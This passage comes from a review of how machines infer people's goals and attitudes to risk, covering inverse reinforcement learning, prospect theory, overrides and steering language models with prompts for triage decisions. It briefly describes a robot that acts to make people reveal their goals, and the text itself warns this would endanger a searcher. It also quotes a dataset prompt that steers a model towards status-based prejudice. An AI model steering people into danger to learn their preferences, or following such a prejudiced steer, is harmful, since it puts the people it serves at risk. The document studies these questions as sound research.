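This result depends on the assumption that a person who does not trust the advice simply decides for herself. Some people might reject advice because they dislike being told what to do, and their refusals would reveal less about their goals than the formula implies.

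The machine also needs an estimate of how much she trusts it. Bhat and colleagues had participants rate their trust on a slider after each building. Without such ratings, a machine could easily infer the wrong weight. Suppose the searcher's weight is really 0.8 and her trust is 0.9, but the machine assumes that her trust is 0.5. It advises her to walk in at ten buildings like this one. If her trust holds steady, there is about a 40% chance that she would follow its advice at all ten. The machine would then put the probability of $w = 0.6$ at about 0.99, compared with about 0.66 if it used the right figure for trust. It would treat her compliance as strong evidence that she doesn't mind the danger, and keep giving her the same bad advice.

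One remedy is to let her choose before she hears the recommendation, at least at some buildings with mid-range threat readings. She couldn't consider the advice before choosing, so this is better done in a rehearsal than on a real mission.

After each choice, Bhat and colleagues average the candidate weights, counting each in proportion to its probability, to give the machine a single number to act on. After one refusal in the example, that average is 0.75. The machine would then recommend the armoured robot whenever the threat probability was above 0.33. The searcher's own threshold is 0.25, so the machine would still accept more risk than the searcher.

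### Choices meant to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person acts alone and pursues her goal as efficiently as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that efficient behaviour often teaches a robot poorly. Someone who wants a robot to make her coffee should show it where the spare coffee is kept, even though she doesn't need any today. The robot also shouldn't adopt her reward function as its own, because it would then try to get coffee for itself.

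Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot about the reward and the robot a reason to learn.

In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

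Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

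Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared efficient and instructive demonstrations on a simulated map, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions at each of two levels of complexity. In their illustrated example, an efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. An instructive demonstrator visited both rewarding areas. Robots that watched instructive demonstrations estimated the reward function more accurately and earned more reward afterwards.

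*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review of how people make decisions, written for robotics researchers, cites evidence that algorithms learn better from people who are deliberately demonstrating a task than from people who are just doing it.

A machine can infer the wrong goals from a person's choice if it doesn't account for the possibility that she is trying to teach it. The searcher might deploy the robot at a threat probability of 0.2, below her own threshold, to show the machine that she is cautious. If the machine assumed that she was perfectly rational and making an ordinary choice, it would infer that her weight on health was above 0.83. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this error only if the person and the machine can each correctly predict how the other will act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program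 a person to follow an agreed strategy, although their model might help train people to teach machines.

### A cockpit that displayed its guess

A simpler way to deal with wrong inferences is to show the person what the machine has inferred and let her correct it. The US Army tried this in the 1990s in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme to build an intelligent assistant for a future attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the assistant's crew intent estimator, which compared the pilots' actions and outside events with a model of the mission's tasks.

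For instance, the aircraft's sensors couldn't detect small-arms fire, but the estimator could infer that the crew was responding to an enemy if the pilot began evasive manoeuvres, swung the weapons round and made certain radio calls. The system could then replace the navigation symbols on the map with threat information.

Four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel showed what the system had inferred: the overall mission context, the pilot's most important task, the copilot's, and the assistant's. A pilot who saw a mistake could press a button to override the inferred task and enter another.

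Eight pilots, in four crews, tried the assistant in a full mission simulator. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they rated how often it recognised that they were responding to an enemy at 4.15 on average. They rated how often it wrongly inferred this when they meant to fly past at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". They still rated the four parts of the display between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. All eight left every display-management function on during the full missions, although they could have turned any of them off.

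Miller and Hannen suggest that predictable behaviour and the task display may have helped pilots tolerate the errors. That is plausible, but they didn't test the assistant without the display, and the ratings come from only eight people. The simulation also included intent estimation for only one task. Helicopter crews' intentions are unusually easy to infer because crews train in set procedures and the system can list nearly everything they might be doing. A searcher in an unfamiliar town may have a goal the designers didn't list.

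### Adding what the person says

Recent methods infer goals from speech as well as actions, since actions alone can leave a goal unclear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) extends the Bayesian approach by modelling how a person with a given goal would both move and speak. An ambiguous request then counts as evidence about the goal, just as a movement does.

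Other researchers give the whole problem to a language model. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests this in a grid world where a simulated person wants a gem behind locked doors and asks an assistant for help. In one case, the person stands by a red door and asks for "a red key for this door". Two red doors block the way to the gem, so a good assistant brings two keys.

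The 52 human participants, who had seen only two worked problems, identified the person's goal 80.4% of the time on average. With nearly the same material, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. With seven worked examples and some extra rules in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 85% and DeepSeek-R1 80%. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help. The models were tested on 20 scenarios, so a single scenario changes a model's score by five percentage points.

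*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that infers a person's goals without a fixed list of possibilities. When BALI helps someone cook, a language model proposes dishes that fit what the cook has said and done, scores them, and revises the list after every step. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely dishes.

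| Method, in 967 simulated cooking sessions | Steps at which the top guess was right | Unneeded steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Stated preferences only (larger language model) | 45% | 11.4 |
| BALI, without questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| BALI, with questions (larger language model) | 79% | 3.1 |

Combining words and actions improved the robot's help more than it improved the accuracy of its top guess. Without questions, BALI's top guess was right only slightly more often than the best rival method's, but BALI took less than half as many unneeded steps. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, so it could often pick an action that suited several of them. The rest of the improvement came from asking roughly two clarifying questions per session.

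The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with real people, in which the system took 12 to 14 seconds to respond at each step. That delay is tolerable in a kitchen but could be too long when there is a threat behind a door.

In both studies, the goal was something concrete, a gem or a dish. The reasons behind an action are harder to infer. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 pairs of people in a task where a guide describes a route and a follower draws it. The participants labelled each of their 2,987 actions with the state of the team's goal, what they thought their partner intended, and their own reason for acting. Six language models then predicted these labels from the session history.

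When guides could see the followers' drawings, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted followers' labels for the team's goal 72% of the time, for the partner's intention 75% and for their own reasons 60%. It predicted guides' labels 41%, 37% and 29% of the time, respectively. The differences between labels may be partly due to the number of options, since participants chose from six for their own reasons and four for the team's goal. Training a small model on the data raised accuracy on followers' reasons to 65–70%, but accuracy on guides' reasons stayed at 30% or below. Followers' thinking was easier to infer because it depended on instructions that the models could read, whereas guides knew the route and planned silently, much as a commander might.

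A person can also state an intention. In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a human and a computer agent moved a shared token through a maze in which each saw different walls. Each could mark a series of squares for the other to visit next. People succeeded 18.5% more often with an agent that planned around these marks than with one that followed a simple shortest-path rule, and 5.6% more often than with one that took account of only one step. No agent inferred the person's wishes from moves alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether stating an intention works better than having the machine infer it.

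That agent learned about the walls from what the person did, and it treated a move as stronger evidence than the absence of one, because taking a passage proves that it is open, but a person may never have tried a passage they didn't take. The same caution applies in the search task. If the armoured robot's battery is flat, the searcher's decision to walk in doesn't show how much weight she gives to health, and the machine should not use it to update its estimate of that weight.

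### Several goals can fit the same acts

A person's early actions are often consistent with many goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a language model infers someone's goal from how they stack blocks. After one uninformative action, the model gave every candidate goal the same likelihood. After the person picked up block A, put it on S and put C on top, the model correctly identified the goal that included this stack.

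*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows how slowly the evidence builds up. It measured how well several models predicted where an agent was going. The best model, which represented beliefs, desires and intentions, was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% at the halfway point and 59% after nine tenths. A supervisor who wants to prevent a dangerous action needs the prediction early, when it is least reliable.

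Observing more choices doesn't always help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions are generally consistent with the same behaviour, and that some early algorithms chose among them by a rule of thumb. Similarly, many weights could explain a perfectly consistent searcher's choices at doors with readings of 0.1 and 0.9, so even a long record of those choices would leave the weight very uncertain. The machine needs choices at other readings to narrow it down.

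A machine could try to bring about choices that reveal a person's goals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a cooking robot that looks for "critical decision points", where recipes with many steps in common begin to differ, and acts to reach them sooner. It identified the person's goal earlier than two rival methods did. This is harmless in a kitchen, but a machine that sent a searcher into buildings that may be unsafe, just to learn how she weighs her goals, would be putting her in danger. It should use simulated buildings instead.

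### Goals change during the task

Lin and colleagues point out that a rescuer may abandon her plan if a task looks too dangerous or beyond her abilities, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. A machine that has gathered a lot of evidence for a person's old goal will be slow to detect the new one.

In the running example, a machine that updates by Bayes' rule is slow to detect a change in the searcher's goals. Suppose she deploys the armoured robot at ten buildings with a threat probability of 0.5, without hearing any advice. Then an urgent call makes her care more about time, and her weight on health, $w$, falls to 0.6. She would have to walk in at seven such buildings before the machine assigned a higher probability to $w = 0.6$ than to $w = 0.8$. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) reports the same problem with a real robot in a cooking task. A method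 that kept updating by Bayes' rule found the cook's first goal, but after the goal changed it struggled to adjust until the final step. The paper's own method, which looks for signs of a switch, recovered faster in simulations. The physical trial was only a demonstration, because the cook was one of the researchers.

Another remedy is to assume a small chance of change before every choice. If the machine allows a 5% chance that her weight has switched since the last building, two walk-ins are enough to make $w = 0.6$ the more likely weight. But two careless choices by a searcher whose goals hadn't changed would have the same effect. Designers have to decide which error is worse. In the search task, mistaking a cautious person for a bold one is probably worse.

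A person's intention can change without their values changing. If the searcher stops searching to carry a casualty to safety, her immediate aim has changed, but she may still give health a weight of 0.8. The machine should therefore revise its estimate of her intention more quickly than its estimate of her weights.

### Beliefs can look like goals

A person's choice depends on both what she wants and what she believes. In the search task, the expected cost of walking in is $10wp$, where $w$ is the weight on health and $p$ is the threat probability. A searcher with $w = 0.8$ who believes the threat probability is 0.5 deploys the armoured robot with probability 0.88, and so does a searcher with $w = 0.6$ who is certain that a threat is inside. An observer could not distinguish the two from their choices at that door, however many she saw.

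Suppose the second searcher distrusts the drone because it missed a threat last week. If the machine treats the drone's reading of 0.5 as her own belief, its estimate of her weight on health will gradually approach 0.8. The machine will then recommend the armoured robot at buildings where she would rather save time, even after the drone is repaired and she believes its readings again. People can also overweight or underweight a probability they know, as prospect theory describes, which would distort the estimate similarly.

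A machine can at least record the facts carefully before it interprets anyone's behaviour. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) tested a system that tracks the state of the world through a story and checks its record before a language model answers questions about the characters' beliefs and goals. Checking the record raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points on three sets of questions and brought it close to human accuracy on two of them. But no such record includes the searcher's own estimate of the threat, so the machine could ask her for it at the door, before she chooses, and use her figure instead of the drone's when it updates its estimate of her weights.

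## Telling a person's values apart from errors about risk

The searcher waits for the armoured robot at a building where the threat probability is only 0.1. By the expected-cost formula, this makes sense only if her weight on health is above 0.91. A machine that assumes she follows the formula will infer that a unit of health matters to her at least ten times as much as a unit of time. That may be true, but her weight may instead be 0.8 and she may think the threat probability is above 0.2. Or an instructor may have drilled her to wait at every door, and she would drop the habit if she considered the time it wastes.

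A machine that can't tell a person's values from her errors about risk will copy the errors and apply them even in decisions where she wouldn't make them. Suppose it infers that a searcher puts a weight of 0.92 on health when her real weight is 0.8. If she later has to choose between a scratch and a delay, both certain to happen if chosen, she has no probabilities to misjudge. The machine would still spend up to 11.5 units of time to save one unit of health, while she would spend at most 4.

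Asking the searcher to estimate the threat won't catch every such error, because she may know the right probability and still give it too much or too little weight.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, changes both the utilities and the probabilities in the expected-utility formula to describe how people actually choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often how things stand now. The value function turns a gain or loss $x$ into a subjective value:

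$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With exponents below 1, the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. With $\lambda$ above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The probability-weighting function then replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight:

$$\pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

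The theory is "cumulative" because it applies $\pi$ to the chance of doing at least as well as each possible gain, or at least as badly as each possible loss. For a gamble with only one nonzero outcome, the score is $\pi(p)\,v(x)$.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, $\lambda$ was 2.25, and $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.17 and a 90% chance gets 0.77.

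Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. The theory scores the two options as follows:

$$v(100) = 100^{0.88} \approx 58 \qquad \pi(0.8)\,v(130) \approx 0.607 \times 72.5 \approx 44$$

The sure sum scores much higher, almost entirely because of the probability weighting. If the person valued money the same way but gave the 80% its proper weight, the gamble would score 58.0 and the sure sum 57.5, so she would narrowly prefer to gamble.

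A machine that assumed expected utility would have to attribute her caution to how she values money. According to the theory, she would swap the gamble for about $74 in cash. To explain that without assuming she distorts the odds, the machine would need an exponent of about 0.39 instead of 0.88, so it would greatly underestimate how much extra money matters to her.

In the 1992 experiment, the computer showed the students the expected value of every gamble, and all 25 were still mostly cautious about likely gains. Their caution therefore didn't come from miscalculating the expected value. With likely losses, they instead gambled in 87% of choices to try to avoid the loss. With unlikely losses, they were cautious in 80% of choices.

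A searcher at a door is mostly choosing between losses. If she distorts the odds as the typical student did but values health and time as before, the threat probability above which she uses the robot shifts. It falls from 0.25 to about 0.19 if her weight on health is 0.8, and rises from 0.67 to about 0.80 if the weight is 0.6. The same distortion therefore makes a person's caution or boldness look stronger than it is.

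Her choice also depends on her reference point. If she treats the wait for the robot as normal, walking in offers a likely gain of time but risks injury, and the injury counts 2.25 times as much as it otherwise would. Even without distorting the odds, a searcher with a weight of 0.8 would then use the robot whenever the threat probability exceeded about 0.13.

### Robots that expect people to be cautious

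*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robots work better with people when the robots use this theory to predict people's choices. It compared the theory with the noisy-choice rule common in inverse reinforcement learning. When most people choose the option with the lower expected reward, that rule can predict at most an even split.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they ran a red light they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%) and the time to answer (eight seconds or unlimited). They also gave the odds as a percentage, as a record of what happened to the previous 380 cars, or not at all. Most participants stopped in every condition, although accelerating had the higher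 expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5%.

At 95%, the two models predicted people's choices about equally well. At 5%, only the prospect-theory model predicted that most people would stop. Each model's score is the logarithm of the gap between its predicted shares of choices and the actual shares, so lower is better. Across all conditions, the prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the noisy-choice model scored −3.3.

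The next task was to stack cups into a tower with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online version preferred the stable tower, and the prospect-theory model again fitted their choices better, scoring −8.7 against −1.3.

Ten people then built towers with the real arm. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, so a robot that expected them to go for the extra point often reached for the cup they wanted. With the robot that expected caution, they finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues treated distance as a measure of safety, because the arm took a longer path when it got in someone's way and had to replan. Participants also felt they worked more efficiently with the robot that expected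 caution, but their preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

These were early experiments, and their prediction results are weaker than they look. In the driving and online cup studies, the researchers appear to have scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, which favours the model with more parameters. The theory could describe the participants once the researchers had fitted it to them, but with its standard parameters, Tversky and Kahneman's medians, it would have led the robot to predict the wrong tower, because the unstable one scores 15.7 and the stable one 14.0.

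A better test used mazes with uncertain rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each of 17 people in one maze and then predicted their moves in another. The prospect-theory model predicted more accurately. People weren't simply cautious, since 12 of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points in the test maze.

Choosing the stable tower also may not have been a mistake, since it removed an 80% chance of getting nothing and reduced the average score by one point. In the driving study, people chose the better option 93% of the time when it was much better than the other.

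### What later studies found

A robot in the field has to work out each partner's attitude to risk while they work together. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that does this. In simulations, it coordinated better with biased partners than an agent that assumed they were rational.

A robot may misjudge a person's attitude to risk. Smith and Zhang studied this with 38 participants, who each played seven pursuit games with a robot that expected them to be either cautious or bold (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). When that expectation was wrong, teams earned less reward and completed fewer games, and participants trusted the robot less.

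The researchers encouraged caution by telling participants that a large penalty was likely, and boldness by telling them that a small penalty was unlikely. The caution or boldness that the robot judged, rightly or wrongly, therefore came from what participants believed about the game. The study shows that misjudging a partner's caution does harm, but it can't show whether a robot could tell if that caution came from the partner's values or from a pessimistic belief about the risk.

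Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how hard it is to tell a person's values apart from errors about risk. Ten people held a robot's handle and tried to reach a target in half a second. The robot either helped or pushed them sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each reach, they could relax or brace against a push. Five people braced more often as the chance rose, while the other five braced largely regardless of it.

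People who always braced gave different reasons. One trusted themselves more than the robot, and another cared only about succeeding and didn't mind the effort. The prospect-theory model set the cost of effort at 0.01 for all five, the lowest value the researchers allowed, which implies that they barely minded effort. That is probably wrong for someone who distrusts the robot, and a machine that relied on it would keep requiring effort from a person who minds it.

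An ordinary logistic regression, which isn't based on any psychological theory, produced similar curves. The prospect-theory parameters for distorted odds also changed a lot when the researchers started the fitting from different values. The pilot had only ten participants, too few to settle whether the theory suits such tasks, but its results are a reason not to treat a good fit as proof of the cause.

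With enough data, separating values from distorted odds may still be possible. In simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained two learners on simulated users' choices between the robot's possible actions. When the users distorted odds and losses, the learner that allowed for this chose better actions than the one that assumed expected utility. That learner did worse when the users followed expected utility, because it had to estimate extra parameters it didn't need. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with real users.

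### Learning from a client's overrides

A machine can also learn about a person's attitude to risk when that person overrules it. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) gives the example of a program that manages a client's investments by moving her money between assets. The client can override the program by buying or selling for herself, and each override is evidence of how much risk she will accept.

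The model extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to cases where the person cares about uncertainty as well as average cost, and only she knows how much. In the worked example, a self-driving taxi scores each route by its average cost plus $\theta$ times its variance, a measure of how much the cost varies. The passenger's $\theta$ is either 0.01 or 0.05.

| Route | Average cost | Variance | Score if $\theta = 0.01$ | Score if $\theta = 0.05$ |
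|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper but unpredictable | 30 | 400 | 34 | 50 |
| Dearer but steady | 35 | 100 | 36 | 40 |

If the taxi assigns equal probability to the two values, it plans with their average, 0.03, and heads for the steady route. A passenger with $\theta = 0.01$ can redirect it where the routes divide. Only that passenger would do so, so the taxi can infer her value from one override by Bayesian updating, and she doesn't have to intervene again. But if overriding is more trouble to her than the 2 units it would save, she will accept the steady route, and the taxi will not learn that she prefers the other.

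The machine's objective can include its own attitude to the risk of misjudging people. It can aim to give good service to the average client, or to a chosen share of all clients, including unusual ones. Capponi and colleagues compared strategies numerically, with three possible values of $\theta$ and no human participants. The taxi came closest to the ideal service when passengers could override it, and was furthest from it when it ignored their attitude to risk.

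An override is good evidence of what a person wants done now, but much weaker evidence of why they want it. The game assumes that the passenger knows the true average and variance of each route, so the taxi would mistake a false belief about traffic for a dislike of uncertainty. Similarly, if an investor sells everything after a frightening headline, the program could mistake a temporary reaction for her lasting attitude to risk.

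### A procedure for separating the causes

The designer can find out more by changing one thing at a time, preferably in a rehearsal. Suppose the searcher keeps using the robot at simulated doors where the probability of a threat is 10%. Before she chooses, the interviewer should ask her how likely she thinks a threat is. If she says 30%, the interviewer should ask why. She may have misread the scan, or she may have noticed fresh footprints that the drone missed, in which case the machine needs correcting. If she accepts the 10% figure and then walks in herself, she was not using the robot because she put too much weight on health.

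If she already believes the 10% figure, the interviewer can show her the odds in another format, such as 10 threats in every 100 buildings with this reading, and can also add up the consequences over many buildings. Over 40 such buildings, using the robot every time takes 400 units of time, and walking in every time leads to four injuries on average. She may decide that 400 units is far too long or that four injuries are far too many. The interviewer learns more about her values from either answer than from her choice at a single building.

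The interviewer should then repeat the choice in both formats on another day, because people are inconsistent even when nothing has changed. When students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman valued the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. A single change of mind could be noise, so the interviewer should check whether the difference between formats recurs.

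A choice between a certain scratch and a certain delay shows how much weight she gives to health, because there are no odds for her to distort. If she still waits for the robot when she is sure the building is empty, neither dislike of harm nor distorted odds can explain it, because there is no harm to avoid.

| What the searcher does | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in once she accepts the scan's estimate | She overestimated the threat | Her information |
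| Accepts the estimate but repeatedly chooses differently in another format | She gives the odds too much or too little weight | The display, and the method of estimating her weight |
| Chooses the same way in every format, and would accept a long delay to avoid a certain scratch | She strongly dislikes harm | The machine's weight on health |
| Waits even when she is sure the building is empty | She is following a habit or a firm limit | Nothing, until she says whether she endorses the rule |

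This procedure can fail because some distortions may persist when the format changes and be mistaken for values. In the driving survey, most people stopped whether they saw "5%" or a record of 19 red lights for 380 cars. The questions should also resemble the real task, since a questionnaire about money would probably be a poor guide to how the searcher behaves at a door. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion, and a student's caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution about unlikely losses.

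### Copy the caution or correct it?

Even if the machine identifies the cause, someone must decide what it should do. One position is that it should serve the preferences a person's choices reveal. The searcher is the one who could get hurt, and a designer would be presumptuous to call her caution an error just because it departs from a formula. She may also have reasons that the formula leaves out, such as the dread she feels at each door.

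The objection to copying a person's choices is that the machine also copies her mistakes, and she may not like the result. At a threat probability of 0.1, no threat is present in nine out of ten deployments. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, trust was low when the person and the robot were both extremely averse to risk, even though their weights matched. The robot acted on expected outcomes, but the person judged it by actual outcomes, so it seemed overcautious.

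The opposing position is that the machine should correct a person's choices towards the goals they would endorse on reflection. Xiong and colleagues come close to this view. They want machines to help people overcome their biases, and to explain disagreements by naming the bias or missing information behind them. They also want the machine's solutions to be both acceptable to the person and correct by the standards of decision theory.

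The main objection is that the machine may be wrong about what needs correcting. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the link between people's behaviour and their decision rules is unclear, and the unstable parameters in the handle experiment illustrate this. A machine that mistakes a person's real fear of injury for a distorted view of the odds would urge her through a door unprotected. Her "considered goals" also come from an interview, and its wording can change her answers.

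The cup-stacking robot predicted that people would prefer the stable tower and kept out of their way, without adopting their caution or trying to talk them out of it. A machine needs to predict people's errors whichever position its designers take, and prediction may be enough for a robot that only has to avoid a collision.

An adviser has to choose between correcting a person's errors about risk and acting on them, and the case for correction is strongest when the error is a false belief. Few people would want a machine to act on their misreading of a scan. The machine should give the searcher the right figure and let her choose again, because if it silently adjusted its advice, she couldn't catch its mistakes. If she rejects the correction, how far the machine may keep arguing depends on its authority to object.

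It is hard to tell values from errors when a searcher knows that the chance is 10%, has seen it expressed as 10 in 100, and still wants the robot. Calling her choice an error assumes that she ought to maximise expected utility, which she may reject. If waiting takes only time that she is free to give, the machine should probably defer to her. But in triage, a medic who spends longer than necessary making sure about one casualty takes that time from the others, who never agreed to her attitude to risk.

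## Setting the machine's priorities to match the person's

Suppose the interview and the searcher's choices both indicate that she gives health a weight of about 0.8. The designer still has to build this estimate into the machine. In a planning system, which chooses actions by calculating their expected rewards, the designer can do this by changing one number. A language model has no such number, so the designer has to describe the person's priorities in words, supply examples or train the model on them.

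### Replacing the weights in a planner

In the search task, when the weight on health is 0.6, the program recommends the armoured robot if the probability of a threat is above 0.67. Raising the weight to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 0.25. Nothing else in the planner changes, so the designer can trace every difference in the advice to the new weight.

Learning a person's weights doesn't change the advice unless the program plans with them. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) compared three versions of the program. A "non-learner" assumed that the person shared its weights. A "non-adaptive learner" estimated the person's weights and used them to predict her trust and her response to advice, but still planned with its own. An "adaptive learner" planned with the estimated weights. In an experiment where the program began with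 no information about people's priorities, participants followed the non-learner's advice at 28.2 of 40 buildings on average, the non-adaptive learner's at 28.7 and the adaptive learner's at 35.6.

Replacing the weights works only if the reward function has a term for everything the person cares about. If the searcher also wants to avoid frightening residents, no value of $w$ can represent that, so the designer has to add a third term and estimate its weight.

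Matching the person's priorities exactly may also be unwise. A searcher with $w = 0.95$ would use the robot whenever the threat probability was above about 0.05, which could make the mission very slow. Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none when a person is extremely risk-averse, but they haven't tested one.

### Telling a language model which error is worse

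The closest equivalent for a language model is to state in the prompt how much worse one error is than another. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tested whether models act on such a statement. The researchers told each model how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, using ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They then worked out which ratio best explained each model's recommendations, given its own probabilities.

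A model told to apply a ratio of 10:1 should have a threshold of about 9%. If it refers patients only above 25%, it is applying a ratio of 3:1 instead of 10:1.

Across 1,248 versions of written cases, GPT-5.4 closely followed the ratios stated in the prompt, even with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's models did so only with reasoning switched on. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini barely shifted without reasoning. When the prompt gave no ratio, all the models treated missed emergencies as the worse error, but how much worse depended on the model and its reasoning setting. If a hospital doesn't state its priority, the model will therefore apply one that the hospital hasn't chosen and can't easily predict.

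A model can make bad decisions even with the right ratio if its probabilities are wrong. Most of the models ranked patients well by urgency but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance of needing emergency care for each patient in a group, but 10% of the group need it. At a ratio of 10:1, these patients should go to hospital, but the model's estimate falls below the 9% threshold. To correct for this, the hospital could find the threshold that works best for that model, using cases reviewed by its own clinicians, and apply it to the model's probabilities outside the model. This works as long as the model keeps ranking patients well and its errors stay stable.

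### One casualty decision, from prompt to answer

A ratio between two errors can't express a medic's loyalty to her unit or her views on blame. For such attributes, In the Moment began with prompts that describe a kind of decision-maker. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* supplies the 62 triage scenarios used for testing, in which cognitive scientists labelled the options as high or low on an attribute.

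In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft. The thief has the more serious injuries, and a medic must decide whom to treat first. *ALIGN* tests Mistral 7B, a small language model, on this scenario with two different prompts. With the neutral prompt, which was to reason step by step from medical knowledge, the model chose the thief and cited the severity of the injuries.

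The other prompt set a target of high moral desert, worded as "a high emphasis on rewarding moral deservingness", and gave the example of patients hurt while helping others. The model now chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, citing that person's greater "moral merit". The patients and options were the same, so the description of the decision-maker had changed the choice.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* sampled five answers from a prompt for the target and five from a prompt for its opposite, and counted the opposite prompt's answers as votes against. Suppose the target is high desert, and the high-desert prompt gives three answers for the thief and two for the other patient, while the low-desert prompt gives five for the thief. A simple majority of the high-desert answers would pick the thief.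 Subtracting the low-desert answers leaves the thief with $3 - 5 = -2$ votes and the other patient with $2 - 0 = 2$, so the method picks the other patient. The subtraction removes some of the model's leaning towards severity. With Llama 2 13B, now a very old model, it raised accuracy from 80% to 83% on high targets and from 76% to 86% on low ones. Taking extra samples from the target prompt alone did not improve accuracy.

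The technique also works for bad attributes. The dataset's prompt for low fairness tells the model to favour patients with high social status and to let its reasoning reflect its prejudices. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that anyone who builds a steerable model must decide which attributes people may steer it by.

Designers can also have the machine copy a person's past decisions. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applied the prompting method to insurance, with one prompt for each of three target decision-makers, and compared it with an older kind of program that relies on prior cases. That program needs a record of earlier decisions, which a new medic wouldn't have.

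### Letting the model score and arithmetic choose

With a prompt alone, the language model still makes the choice, and its own leanings can affect it. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, split the job in two. The model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, after seeing five similar examples with their correct scores. A formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile. If $s_k(a)$ is option $a$'s score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the person's target, the formula picks the option with the smallest distance

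$$d(a) = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(s_k(a) - t_k\right)^2}$$

Suppose the model scores two choices on merit focus, the programme's later name for much the same thing as moral desert. Treating the thief scores 0.1 and treating the other patient scores 0.9. A medic whose own score is 0.6 is 0.5 away from the first choice and 0.3 away from the second, so the system treats the other patient.

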